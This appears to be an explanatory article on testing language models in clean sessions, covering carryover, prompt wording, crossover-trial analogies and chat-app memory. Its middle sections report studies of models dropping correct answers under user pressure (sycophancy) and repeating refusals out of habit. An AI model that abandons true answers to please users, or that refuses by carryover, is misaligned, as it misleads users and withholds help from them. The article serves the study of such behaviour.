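# Clean-session experiments on language models: testing behaviour without memory carryover or shared prompt wording

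## What a clean-session experiment is meant to rule out

A clean-session experiment tests a language model by starting every run in a new conversation that contains only what the experimenter put there. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are programs that have learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Users notice that a model has habits, such as flattering them, refusing harmless requests or giving unwanted advice. A habit may belong to the model, or it may come from something earlier in the conversation or from the wording of the request, and there is usually no way to tell which from within a single chat. The clean-session design tries to separate these causes by using a new session for every run, testing several independently written wordings of the same request, introducing constraints one at a time, and keeping a word-for-word record of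 everything that passes between experimenter and model.

### How a chat model produces a reply

The model itself stores nothing between messages. Each time the user sends one, the software passes the model the conversation so far, and the model writes a continuation. The text available to the model is its context window, which *Context windows*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, compares to working memory. The window holds a system prompt (standing instructions from whoever runs the product, usually invisible to the user), then the earlier messages and replies, then the new message. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay the same from one turn to the next. The model can refer in its tenth reply to something from the user's second message because that message is still in the window.

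A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model uses the longer text for the next step. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. The software raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one.

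Temperature can change how often a behaviour appears in a test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has just finished stating a fact, and that at temperature 1 it has a 70% chance of stopping there and a 30% chance of starting a sentence of advice. At temperature 0.5 the chance of advice falls to about 16%, and near zero it almost disappears. An experimenter who tested only at the lowest setting would conclude that this model never adds advice. On some current models she can't choose the temperature. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave it out of their requests. Whether or not she can set it, a single reply is weak evidence, so she needs to measure how often the advice appears over many replies.

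Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, give a formula in which a reply depends on the weights, the context and a random draw. A new conversation removes the effects of the earlier context but not those of the weights.

Experimenters mostly send their requests through an API (application programming interface), which lets programs communicate with the model. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes each such request as "independent and stateless". Anthropic's API also requires the developer to send the full history every time, according to *Using the Messages API*, although a feature still in beta keeps the conversation on Anthropic's servers for a few minutes. The developer can also make up Claude's earlier replies in that history. Whoever writes the request therefore controls the conversation that the model reads, and can start a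 new session by sending a request with no history.

A session is one conversation with a model, from the first message to the last. Some researchers use the word more broadly. The *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) count a whole batch run as a session, so a hundred separate one-message requests could be one session instead of a hundred. It helps to check which definition a methods section uses.

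### A question that one long chat cannot answer

Suppose a hypothetical experiment tests whether a model adds advice when a user asks only for facts. The user asks how much caffeine a cup of filter coffee contains. A reply counts as adding advice if it recommends something, such as not drinking coffee in the evening, but not if it only gives a figure, or a range and the reason for it.

Suppose an experimenter asks a model twelve factual questions in a single chat, and seven of the replies contain advice (these numbers are invented). During the chat, she complains once about the tips, and before the sixth question she mentions that she has been sleeping badly. She also words each question differently. Some ask for "just the facts", some ask for a brief answer, and some do neither.

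The count of seven out of twelve may reflect a habit of the model. But from the second question onward the model was also reading its own earlier replies, and a fifth tip is a natural continuation of a conversation that already contains four. The remark about sleep gave the model a reason to offer advice, while the complaint gave it a reason not to. The request for brevity may have left no room for advice, which doesn't mean the model had no inclination to give any. Each of these is a confound, meaning something that changes along with the factor under test and could explain the result instead. Asking the model at the end why it keeps giving advice won't show which explanation is right, because its answer would also be a continuation of the same text.

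*Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems* (O'Brien, 2025), a guide for people who test military software, uses the standard vocabulary of designed experiments. A factor is a variable that may affect the outcome, and the tester either holds it constant or varies it systematically. The experimenter did neither in her chat. She also had no conditions, which are versions of an experiment that differ from each other in a stated way. She ran one trial, though she probably thought she had run twelve. A trial is one run of one prompt, or of one fixed series of prompts, under one condition, and her twelve replies all came from a single run in which every reply could depend on the ones before it.

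### Three explanations and what each predicts

There are three kinds of possible cause in the caffeine chat: a stable tendency of the model, the accumulated conversation (including anything the product has stored about the user), and the wording of the prompt. The expected effect of resetting the session or rewriting the request depends on which kind is responsible.

| Source of the behaviour | Same words, new session | New wording, new session |
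|---|---|---|
| Stable tendency | Persists | Persists |
| Accumulated conversation | Weakens or disappears | Weakens or disappears |
| Wording of the prompt | Persists | Changes |

The experimenter needs to both start a new session and reword the request, with enough trials of each combination to distinguish real differences from random variation in the outputs. A new session alone cannot separate a stable tendency from an effect of wording, because both persist when the same prompt is reused. If the experimenter only rewords the request within the old chat, the earlier text can still influence the answer.

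There are real cases of all three patterns. Schulz and Scheuber discuss one involving accumulated conversation, a 2025 experiment in which Ben-Zion and colleagues gave GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, the twenty items of a clinical anxiety questionnaire. Given only the items, GPT-4 scored in the range that indicates little or no anxiety in people. When a story about a car accident or a military ambush came first, it scored in the high range. The story did not change the model's weights, and Schulz and Scheuber class its effect as an in-context state, which is present while the text is in the context window and gone in a fresh conversation.

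Prompt wording accounts for an apparent difference in moral outlook between models. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever and diverts it to a track where it kills one. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl had reported in 2025 that an OpenAI model built for step-by-step reasoning chose to sacrifice the one far more often than the ordinary model GPT-4o did. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) reran the test on GPT-4o and three other models, with four wordings and 100 requests for each. On the original prompt, worded "Should I pull the lever?", GPT-4o answered yes 14% of the time. The figure was 100% when he described the scenario instead of just naming it, and 99% when he asked whether pulling the lever is morally permissible. Most of the gap came from the 69% of replies to the original prompt that were refusals or gave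 no clear answer, which Himmelreich attributes to the request for personal advice in "Should I". These were separate API requests with no system prompt, so clean sessions alone would not have corrected the mistake.

GPT-4o behaved differently on the footbridge version, where the only way to stop the trolley is to push a person in front of it. It answered no in 97% to 100% of trials under all four wordings, which is consistent with a stable tendency. However, the smaller model GPT-4o-mini said yes to pulling the lever under every wording Himmelreich tried, including one that swapped the meanings of yes and no, so its stable tendency may have been to prefer the word "yes". Himmelreich also treats the existence of any underlying disposition as a hypothesis. A model might instead construct its answer from the prompt, and he concedes that his data cannot settle which is true.

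### What each part of the design prevents

New sessions guard against carryover, the effect of an earlier turn, trial or session on a later answer. In the caffeine test, they keep the first tip from leading to the second. Wording the request in several ways guards against mistaking a reaction to one phrase, such as "Should I", for a reaction to the request itself.

An experimenter who adds several constraints at once can't tell which one changed the model's behaviour. Suppose she wants a model to stop giving advice, so she asks for facts only, in one sentence, without addressing the reader. If the advice disappears, she knows that the combination works, but not whether the model followed the instruction about facts or one sentence was too short for both a fact and a tip. If she adds the constraints one at a time, in an order fixed beforehand, she can see at which step the advice stops.

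Verbatim records preserve details that an experimenter's summary might leave out. If the question had been what a person *ought to know* about caffeine, which comes close to inviting advice, a note that reads "asked for facts, got a tip" would hide that wording. Records also help with changes that nobody in the experiment made. Himmelreich sent GPT-4o the same trolley prompt on 5 March and again on 14 March 2026, to what the API reported as the same model version, and the share of yes answers fell from 30% to 14%. He suspects a change in the safety filters or other software around the model. OpenAI's responses include a code that identifies the configuration behind each reply, but he had not saved it, so his suspicion remains unconfirmed.

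Researchers already routinely combine several of these measures. *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* (2025) compared models on two standard creativity tests, running each trial in an isolated session to avoid carryover, using two wordings for each test, and logging every API call. The paper notes that many more wordings could, and arguably should, be explored.

### Older versions of the problem

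Carryover was a problem in medical trials long before anyone tested a chatbot. In a crossover trial, each participant receives both treatments and so serves as their own comparison. In the simplest design, some people receive treatment A and then B, and the others receive B and then A. *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* explains that if A is a drug and B a placebo, what remains of the drug in the second period can make the placebo look effective.

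The usual remedy for carryover is a washout, a gap long enough for the first treatment to wear off. Konigorski, Ried‐Larsen and Schmid (2026), in *Digital N‐of‐1 trials and their application in experimental physiology*, describe a hypothetical trial that compares how walking and interval training affect one person's blood sugar. If the effect of a bout of exercise lasts more than a day, daily measurements mix the effects of the two treatments. A washout would fix that but make the trial longer, and the researchers have to estimate its length from what they know of the biology. In drug trials, withdrawing treatment to get a clean measurement can also harm the patient.

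Treatment order is a separate problem. In the sequence AABB, anything that changes over the weeks, such as fitness or the weather, looks like a difference between A and B. Counterbalancing means ordering the treatments so that both occur in the early and the late periods, for instance ABBA for some participants and BAAB for others.

The nearest precedent in computing comes from audits of search engines. Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017) studied how far Google tailors its results to the user in *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, an extended version of a 2013 conference paper. They noticed that one query could affect the results of the next. When a search from Boston for "hawaii" was immediately followed by a search for the clothing shop "urban outfitters", Google returned the shop's branches in Hawaii as well as the one in Boston. To measure this carryover, they ran two browsers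 side by side. One searched for a first term, waited, and then searched for a second, while the other searched only for the second. When the two searches were less than ten minutes apart, the browsers shared on average only seven of ten results. The carryover disappeared after ten minutes, so they waited eleven minutes between queries from then on. Bing and DuckDuckGo showed no such effect. Hoang et al. (2015), in *Domain-specific queries and Web search personalization*, adopted the same eleven-minute wait, and give the example of a search for "python" that skews the results of a later search for "programming language" towards Python.

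The eleven-minute wait is a washout based on direct measurement, unlike most washouts in medicine. Two other precautions from the same audit carry over well to language models. Hannák and colleagues ran the same query from all accounts at the same moment, so that changes over time affected every condition equally. They also set up one account to duplicate another exactly. Any difference between those two had to be noise, and they counted only larger differences as personalisation. After Himmelreich's nine days in March, the first precaution looks wise for chat models, because an experimenter who runs all of one condition on Monday and all of the other the following week has confounded the condition with the date.

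### Why a model can start again and a person cannot

A washout period can't return a patient to their state before the first treatment, because the patient has aged, learned the routine and formed expectations. Nobody can keep an untouched copy of the patient for comparison either. Schulz and Scheuber point out that a trained model can be copied exactly, so a copy that never read the ambush story preserves the model's earlier state. For a chat model whose weights stay fixed, an empty context window provides the same comparison immediately, without a half-life to estimate.

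That holds only if nothing outside the context window carries over into the next session. Schulz and Scheuber add this condition themselves, noting that a summary of an earlier conversation, or a memory file that the system reads at every start, is text like any other and that a fresh start has to leave it out. Many products include such text. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, starts each conversation by loading notes that Claude wrote in previous sessions, so a new session there is not a clean one.

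## How earlier turns in a conversation change later answers

In the caffeine chat, the model's first tip may have made the later ones more likely. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of carryover in three other behaviours: refusal, sycophancy (going along with a user's confidence or self-doubt instead of the facts) and hallucination (in their test, any wrong answer to a factual question). They asked a model a long series of questions on similar topics and checked each reply for the behaviour.

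One measure of how much a reply depends on the previous one adds the probability that a behaviour occurs again when it has just occurred to the probability that it stays absent when it was just absent. If the previous reply makes no difference, the behaviour occurs with the same probability *p* either way, so the sum is *p* + (1 − *p*) = 1. A score above 1 means that replies tend to resemble the one before. On SORRY-Bench, a set of mostly unsafe requests, models that had just refused did so again 90% of the time, and models that had just complied did so again 67% of the time, for a score of 1.57.

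A model may refuse two similar requests in a row because both deserve refusal, even if its first reply had no effect on the second. Simhi and colleagues therefore ran a further test on one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They drew the conversations from only 200 questions, so that the same question came up many times, sometimes after a refusal and sometimes after a compliant reply. The table gives the scores for the two question sets used for each behaviour. The first two score columns are averages over three open models.

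| Behaviour | Similar questions in a row | Questions in random order | Same question, different previous reply (Llama 3.1 8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1.57 and 1.59 | 1.09 and 1.04 | 1.17 and 1.05 |
| Sycophancy | 1.33 and 1.14 | 1.12 and 1.06 | 1.20 and 1.13 |
| Hallucination | 1.13 and 1.12 | 1.00 and 1.01 | 1.03 and 1.03 |

Some carryover remains when the question is held fixed, but for refusal it is far smaller than the first column suggests. Simhi and colleagues take the drop under random ordering as a sign that carryover depends on a coherent conversation. The drop could equally mean that much of the original score came from the similarity of the questions.

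Hallucination has the lowest scores in every column. Simhi and colleagues tentatively suggest that this is because hallucination is an umbrella term for many different failures, whereas refusal is a single well-defined behaviour inside a model. They compared the model's average internal state when a behaviour was present with its average state when it was absent. The angle between the two was 34 to 67 degrees for refusal, 15 to 28 for sycophancy and only 6 to 14 for hallucination. A simpler possibility is that refusals are easy to copy. "I can't help with that" works as a reply to almost any request, but a wrong answer about one film can't be reused when the next question is about another.

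Even the fixed-question test does not control the model's earlier reply. Whatever led the model to refuse the previous request was still in the context window when it answered the next one, so the test cannot separate the effect of the refusal from the effect of its cause. To measure the effect of the reply itself, an experimenter has to edit it directly.

### Replacing one reply and replaying the rest

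In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) took 237 finished conversations in which a simulated user had revealed a task piece by piece and the model had done worse than when it received the whole task at once. The five models included GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. The researchers replaced one of the model's replies with the word "Acknowledged", then resent the user's later messages unchanged and had the model write a new reply to each. In 63.7% of the conversations, replacing at least one of the replies improved the final result.

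That percentage overstates what the editing did. Li and colleagues had picked conversations that went badly, and some of these would go better on a second attempt by luck. They also tried about six edits per conversation, so each conversation had several chances to improve by luck. Results varied between runs even though the temperature was zero throughout. When they took the most influential edit from each of 60 conversations and ran it twice more, only 43 of the 60 gave the same kind of result (better, unchanged or worse) all three times.

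As a control, the researchers also left the original reply in place in 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B and had the model rewrite everything after it. The edited versions still scored higher than these unedited reruns, by an average of 0.085 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of 219 edits, 57 did better than the unedited rerun, 127 did the same and 35 did worse. A single earlier reply can therefore change how a conversation ends, although most don't. How close the reply was to the end made almost no difference.

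Over nearly 3,000 conversations, replacing all the earlier replies at once raised scores by an average of 0.027, but the effect varied widely by task. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that required the model to call software functions and fell by 0.133 on programming tasks, presumably because an earlier reply often held code that the model still needed. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), which examines multi-turn maths problems, describes cases in which a detail that the model invented early on stayed in the conversation and led to a wrong answer several turns later.

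Newer models may be less prone to these problems, at least in programming. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026), spreading a task over several turns lowered eight models' accuracy by an average of 36 percentage points, but GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4 kept at least 85% accuracy in every multi-turn programming test.

In *Beyond the Final Prompt*, Tannenbaum (2026) had a model answer the last message of each of 180 real conversations twice, once with the earlier conversation and once without it. A second model judged whether the two answers differed enough to change what the user would do, and they did in an estimated 44.7% of cases. Tannenbaum generated only one answer under each condition, so we can't compare this figure with how often two answers to the same full conversation would have differed by that standard. Some last messages, such as "Which one would you choose?", also make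 no sense alone, so a clean-session experiment needs requests that are complete in themselves.

### Following a model after it gives in

In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) used a four-step procedure to study what happens after a user talks a model out of a correct answer.

The first is an entry test, in which the model must answer a factual question correctly in two independent wordings, each in its own conversation. Without this test, a wrong answer later might only mean that the model could never answer the question, or that it had got one wording right by luck. The test is strict. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, passed it on 313 of 1,500 questions, and no other model that Dutta and colleagues ran on their own computers passed on more.

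The user then pressures the model in up to four messages that build on one another. The user first says that the answer is wrong and gives a false one, then claims to be certain of it, then insists, and finally cites a trusted reference. The researchers chose the false answer beforehand and used the same one in all four messages.

The researchers stop pressuring the model as soon as it explicitly states the false answer. Hedging or making a different mistake doesn't count. They then save the whole conversation word for word.

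Finally, they start several branches from the saved copy. In one they repeat the question immediately, in another they first insert a few neutral exchanges, and in a third they reword the question. They also ask it in a new session with no history. Nothing added in one branch appears in another, so asking the question in one cannot affect the answer in the next.

In one of their examples, Llama 3.2 3B correctly placed the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in Sarajevo under both wordings. The user then insisted that it happened in Belgrade until the model agreed. When asked again in the same conversation, the model mentioned Sarajevo but did not give it as a definite answer. In a new session, it confidently answered Sarajevo.

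A single score for how easily a model gives in would not show whether it later returns to the correct answer. Llama 3.2 3B adopted the false answer on 95.8% of the questions it had passed, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B, another small model, did so on 92.5%. But when Dutta and colleagues asked again in the same conversation, the DeepSeek model returned to the correct answer in all 62 cases, while Llama did so in only 24 of 300.

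### A fresh session changes several things at once

In a new session, Llama answered 267 of the same 300 questions correctly, compared with 24 in the old conversation. The user's pressure may not explain the whole difference, because the new session also lacked the model's own statement of the false answer, its earlier correct answer, and the rest of the argument. The researchers also changed the request, asking the model to set aside the user's claims in the old conversation and to answer independently in the new one.

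Dutta and colleagues therefore call a fresh session a composite reset. It can show that something in the history affected the answer, but not which part. In the caffeine test, for example, if the advice disappears in a new session, the cause could be the loss of the earlier tips, the remark about sleep or the length of the chat.

Matched histories, which are conversations that differ in one chosen element and end with the same question, can narrow this down. Dutta and colleagues took 46 cases in which Llama 3.2 3B had adopted a false answer and gave the model four versions of the earlier conversation. They kept the final request and the random seed (the number that fixes the software's random choices) the same.

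| What came before the final request | Correct answers, out of 46 |
|---|---|
| The question, the correct answer, the pressure and the false answer | 16 |
| The question and the model's correct answer | 32 |
| The question and the reply "I have noted the question." | 42 |
| Nothing | 41 |

The last two rows are nearly identical, so an earlier exchange in the context window did no harm in itself. The content of that exchange did matter, as the drop from 42 to 16 shows.

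In the second row, the model had its own correct answer in front of it but, surprisingly, got nine fewer right than the model with an empty window. Only one of its 14 failures was the false answer. The final request told the model to disregard any prior claims, and perhaps it disregarded its own correct one. Nobody has tested that explanation, and the difference may be chance. Dutta and colleagues made six comparisons of this kind across three models, and each additional comparison makes it more likely that at least one will look real by luck. They applied a standard correction that requires stronger evidence for each comparison, and only the difference between 16 and 42 remained statistically significant.

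The other two models showed no reliable improvement. Qwen 3.5 4B went from 27 to 30 correct out of 31 when a neutral exchange replaced the full history, and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model went from 30 to 33 out of 34. Both scored close to the maximum even under pressure, which left little room for improvement. Dutta and colleagues also tested six larger models through online services and found no general benefit from a reset. Across 87 cases in which those models had given in, they were correct 79 times with the history kept and 75 times without it. So far, the large effect has been found only in Llama 3.2 3B under heavy pressure, and it can't be assumed to apply to every model.

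### Separating the user's pressure from the model's own words

The four histories don't separate the effects of the user's pressure and the model's false answer, because both are present in the first row and absent from the second. Dutta and colleagues tried to separate them in two other ways, but the results don't agree.

In an earlier run on the same 46 cases, before a rerun changed some of the figures, Llama got 7 right with the full history. Replacing the user's last push with neutral text but keeping the false answer that followed raised this only to 9. Deleting both the push and the false answer raised it to 20. Removing the model's own false answer seems to account for much of the second gain.

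The other test used 167 saved conversations from Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3.5 4B. Dutta and colleagues separately varied whether the user asserted the false claim or only quoted it as unverified, and whether the model's turn contained its real false answer or a similar quotation. The models repeated the falsehood in 70 of 167 cases when the history contained the assertions and the false answer, and in 13 when it presented the claim as an unverified quotation. Changing only the model's turn made an average difference of less than ten points. This suggests that the user's assertions were the main cause, although labelling the claim "unverified" also warns the model, so the comparison both removes the assertion and adds a warning.

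Leaving out the pressure is a cleaner way to study the effect of a model's own words. *Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) uses matched pairs of conversations that differ in a single token. The user asks "Is chess a sport?", Armstrong fills in either "Yes" or "No" as the model's reply, and the user then asks a different yes-or-no question about chess. Because the conversations are otherwise identical, any difference in the second answer must come from that word.

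Armstrong planted an answer to the first question in each of 3,600 question pairs and tested 22 open models on the second. In 21 of the models, the planted answer shifted the probability of a "yes" to the second question by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points. Surprisingly, in Llama 3.1 8B, an earlier "yes" made a later "yes" more likely for only 19% of the pairs. In one version of Qwen3 4B, the share was 12% when the system prompt told the model to answer as a survey respondent and 81% when it told the model to be a helpful assistant. Answers that a model writes itself may have a different effect.

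This matters for the caffeine test because earlier tips might encourage another one, or a model that has already given four might hold back the fifth. To find out which, the experimenter can write matched histories that all end with the caffeine question. One contains several earlier questions with the model's full replies. Another is identical except that she has cut the tips and left the facts. A third replaces every reply with "Noted." to show whether the number of turns matters, and a clean session provides the baseline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that advice appears in 60 of 100 replies after the full history and in about 25 of 100 in each of the other conditions. Then the earlier tips are the likely cause. To test the remark about sleep, she would compare two histories that differ only in that sentence.

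### Telling a model to ignore the conversation

A user might type "ignore everything above" instead of starting a new session. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) tested how well this works. A simulated user pushed a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question over several turns, and Shnaidman then tried different ways of undoing the effect. He tested seven open models on two sets of questions, which made 14 combinations, and counted a model as recovered on a set if it closely matched its own results in a clean conversation.

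Asking the model to ignore the earlier pressure restored 2 of the 14. Having the user admit to being wrong also restored 2, and asking the model to check its own answer restored 3. Replacing the conversation with a neutral summary restored 11, and deleting the history restored all 14.

Shnaidman also removed the pressure one step at a time, in the five combinations where its effect was strong. With all the pressure in place, the models gave the wrong answer 0.46 more probability than they did in a clean conversation, even after a request to start over. Without the strongest message the excess was 0.41, and without the two strongest it was 0.28. It fell to zero only when every message pushing the wrong answer was removed. A neutral conversation had no such effect, which rules out length as the explanation. As Shnaidman acknowledges, the deleted turns contained the model's replies as well as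 the user's claims, so this experiment can't separate their effects either.

Correcting an earlier answer helps some models more than others. *The Cost of Conversation* (2026) tested models that answer questions about videos. Telling LLaVA-Video-7B that its earlier answer was wrong raised its accuracy by 1 point, while hiding its earlier replies raised it by 22 points. For three other models, including GPT-4.1, the two methods worked about equally well. An experimenter who wants a clean session should start a new one instead of relying on the model to disregard earlier turns.

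### How the pressure arrives

A conversation's effect on the final answer also depends on how its content is spread across the turns. Dutta and colleagues gave three models the same four pressure messages in two arrangements. The user either sent the messages over four turns or sent filler in the earlier turns and all four messages in the last. Both arrangements had the same number of turns, the same length and the same fixed intermediate replies from the model, and the researchers evaluated only the final answer.

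Qwen 3.5 4B adopted the false answer in 51 of 110 cases when the pressure came gradually and in 21 of 110 when it came all at once, a difference of 27.3 percentage points. The results for the other two models were inconclusive. Llama 3.2 3B adopted the false answer in 69 of 105 cases under gradual pressure and 59 of 105 under immediate pressure, a difference that was not statistically significant after correction. The DeepSeek model did so in 57 of 80 and 58 of 80 cases, respectively. The filler was meaningless strings of words, so these conversations were not much like real ones.

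An earlier version of this test put all four messages at the beginning, which produced a difference of 52.5 points for the DeepSeek model. The difference disappeared once the messages came at the end, so it was apparently an effect of how recently the model had read them rather than of gradual pressure.

The choice of pressure script greatly affected the results. Before seeing any responses, two authors each wrote six one-message scripts, some blunt and others as mild as "I might be misremembering". Dutta and colleagues compared these twelve with a single contradiction from their original script. On average, the new scripts produced less false adoption than the original, by 13 points for Qwen 3.5 4B, 22 for Llama 3.2 3B and 29 for the DeepSeek model. Both authors' sets of scripts lowered the average for every model, but individual scripts for Qwen ranged from 22 points below the original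 to 8 points above it. These figures come from only 23 to 37 questions per model, so the result for any one script is rough.

The script also affects how much difference a reset makes. After a politer kind of disagreement, Llama 3.2 3B recovered in 32 of 47 cases with the conversation still in place and in 39 of 47 in a new session, a small gap compared with 24 and 267 out of 300. Reports of the size of a carryover effect should therefore include the exact text that produced it.

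*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) varies the pressure more neatly. The user's push has identical wording in all 13 conditions, and only the lead-in changes, for example to an appeal to authority or an expression of despair. Most lead-ins have three wordings, so that the result doesn't depend on a single phrase.

### What a reset throws away

A product could automatically use fresh sessions to undo a model's false beliefs. Dutta and colleagues tested this approach on Qwen 3.5 4B and Llama 3.2 3B. Whenever the model changed its answer during a conversation, the software put the original question to the same model in one fresh session and a reworded version in another. If the two answers agreed, the software returned that answer, and otherwise it returned none.

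The policy was meant to stop the model from sticking to false answers, and it reduced such cases from 2 to 0 out of 200. But Dutta and colleagues also tested it on 200 cases in which the user's correction was right. The model ended up with the correct answer in 163 of these without the policy and in none with it. The fresh sessions contained neither the user's correction nor the evidence for it, so the model could only answer as it would have without them.

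Adding evidence to a conversation without deleting its history has had mixed results. Shnaidman kept the full history of pressure and inserted a block of trusted evidence based on the answer key, and accuracy rose from 37% to 93%. Dutta and colleagues took 115 conversations where a model had already given in to a user's false claim and added verified passages that contradicted the claim. They got a correct answer in only 24.

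## How to keep earlier sessions out of a trial

A model may receive text from earlier sessions even in a new chat. Suppose an experimenter runs every trial of the caffeine test in a new ChatGPT chat on her own account. If she mentioned last month that she was sleeping badly, ChatGPT may give the model that fact along with her question about coffee. Running more trials would not expose this confound, because every trial would contain it.

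Storing an earlier chat doesn't by itself affect a trial, because only text that the model reads while answering can affect the answer. A company may keep a copy of a chat for weeks without giving it to the model again. But deleting a chat may leave behind a note that the product made from it, and the model can read that note in later sessions.

### Requests sent through an API

A program that queries a model usually keeps a list of messages and adds each question and reply to it. If the program doesn't empty the list between trials, the second trial's request contains the whole first trial. The experimenter can prevent this by building a new list for each trial. To check, she saves the exact text of each request just before sending it.

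Leaks of this kind are hard to diagnose from the replies alone. In *Possible context leakage between API calls?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer had removed an instruction about clicking a gear icon, but the model still mentioned a gear. Someone replied that the program might be resending the model's earlier messages, or using an identifier that brings back a stored conversation. The model might also have thought of a gear unprompted, since many programs use one as the symbol for settings. The developer could test this by sending the request many times from a new program that had never mentioned a gear and counting how often one appears.

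Earlier messages can also enter a trial through identifiers, which are harder to notice than resent text. With OpenAI's API, a developer can continue a conversation by sending the previous response's identifier, and the server then supplies the earlier messages. Google's *Interactions API* offers the same feature for Gemini. Both services store requests by default, but the developer can turn storage off by setting "store" to false. OpenAI saves individual responses for 30 days by default, but this limit does not apply to its "conversation" objects, so an old identifier left in a script could bring back text from months ago. The experimenter should leave out all such identifiers and turn storage off as a second precaution.

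According to OpenAI's *Compact a response*, when a developer links a new request to a previous response, the system instructions from that response do not carry over. The earlier messages do, so a developer who notices that the old instructions have stopped working might wrongly conclude that the session is new.

Comparing input token counts is a quick way to check for carryover. OpenAI bills all the earlier input in a linked chain as input to the new request, and Anthropic reports the input count with each reply (12 tokens for the message "Hello, Claude"). For example, if the same caffeine question took 20 tokens in one trial and 900 in another, the second request contained something else. The count doesn't change when text is replaced with other text of the same token length, so researchers still need the saved requests.

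### What a chat app adds

Chat apps can store information about a user and give it to the model in later sessions, which is called persistent memory. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it. If the user turns memory off and then on again, ChatGPT may form new memories from the old chats. A new account with no history is therefore safer than a cleaned-up old one.

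Claude's memory is on by default for individual users and off by default for organisations, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Claude saves facts during a chat, so something the experimenter mentions in one trial may be available in another a minute later. By default it doesn't save health information, which might exclude her remark about sleep, but it could save that she runs a coffee shop. Pausing memory stops Claude from using it, while resetting it deletes it permanently.

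On paid plans, Claude can also search past chats unless the user turns this off with a separate switch. These searches appear in the conversation, so the user can see when one has happened. Memory can have less visible effects. ChatGPT may use remembered details about a user, such as a location or dietary preference, to word a web search, which changes the results even if the reply never mentions those details.

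Custom instructions are requests that the user writes once and the app applies to every ordinary chat. A forgotten instruction to be brief could suppress advice in every trial of the caffeine test, and the results would still look consistent. The experimenter should clear the field and save a copy of the settings page before the first trial and again after the last.

A researcher using a chat app can't remove the app's system prompt. The prompt need not contain anything from an earlier trial, but the company can change it from one day to the next. The app may add other details too. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Gemini by default uses the user's general area, taken from the internet connection or from a home or work address in the Google account. No session in a chat app is therefore strictly clean. The researcher can reduce the effect of these differences by alternating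 the conditions throughout the experiment and by repeating part of the test through the API, where she writes the system prompt herself or leaves it out.

Grouping trials in one project, a folder of chats and files that share a purpose, also connects them. Claude gives each project its own memory. ChatGPT has a "project-only" setting that blocks information from outside the project but still lets chats inside it draw on one another.

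Retrieval stores carry a similar risk. Software searches these collections of documents for passages related to the user's question and adds those passages to the context window. If the software also saves each finished trial to the collection, the best match for a question about caffeine will probably be the previous trial's answer about caffeine. The experimenter can prevent this by using a read-only collection that contains only the test materials, and can check that it worked by recording which passages the software retrieved in each trial.

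### What temporary chats leave out

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all offer a mode that keeps a chat out of the user's history. The table shows how these modes worked in late 2026, according to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Use incognito chats* and Google's *Use Gemini Apps*.

| | ChatGPT temporary chat, set to "Unpersonalized" | Claude incognito chat | Gemini temporary chat |
|---|---|---|---|
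| Uses memory | No | No | No |
| Uses the user's standing instructions | No | Yes, both preferences and writing styles | Unclear: no "personalized responses", but no explicit mention of instructions |
| Adds to memory | Only if the user saves the chat and memory is on | No | No |
| Other differences from a normal chat | No plugins | Not available in projects; no file creation or code in the newest version | No connected apps or customised versions of Gemini |

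A study that uses ChatGPT's temporary chats should state in its methods section whether they were personalised. Notebookcheck, a technology news site, reports that since 27 August 2026 users have been able to choose a personalised version, which draws on memories, custom instructions and plugins. The user has to choose before the first message and can't change the setting afterwards. Even in the unpersonalised version, OpenAI may use limited information from earlier conversations in rare, high-risk situations. This is unlikely to matter for questions about coffee, but it could matter a great deal in a study of how ChatGPT responds to users in distress.

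Claude users can instead turn memory off for a single chat. This keeps existing memories out of the current trial, but the chat stays in the history, where a later trial can find it by searching.

Providers' pages don't always agree. OpenAI's *Temporary Chats on the ChatGPT macOS app* describes a "blank slate" but says ChatGPT will still follow custom instructions, while the main help page says the unpersonalised version won't. Google's help page says Gemini's temporary chats are available only on personal accounts, but its *Control whether your users can have temporary chats and delete conversations* (2026) announced in June that administrators could allow them for users in their organisations. Experimenters should test the exact app and account they plan to use.

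### Choosing an access route

| Access route | What could carry over | What the experimenter can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| API request without history or identifiers | Mistakes in her own program | The full request and the token count |
| Logged-in chat app | Memory, past chats, instructions, project files, connected apps | The settings and any sources shown, but not all the text that the model reads |
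| Temporary or incognito chat | Whatever the provider still applies | The same as in the logged-in app |
| Model on her own computer | Chat history or files kept by the software that runs it | Everything, down to the individual tokens |

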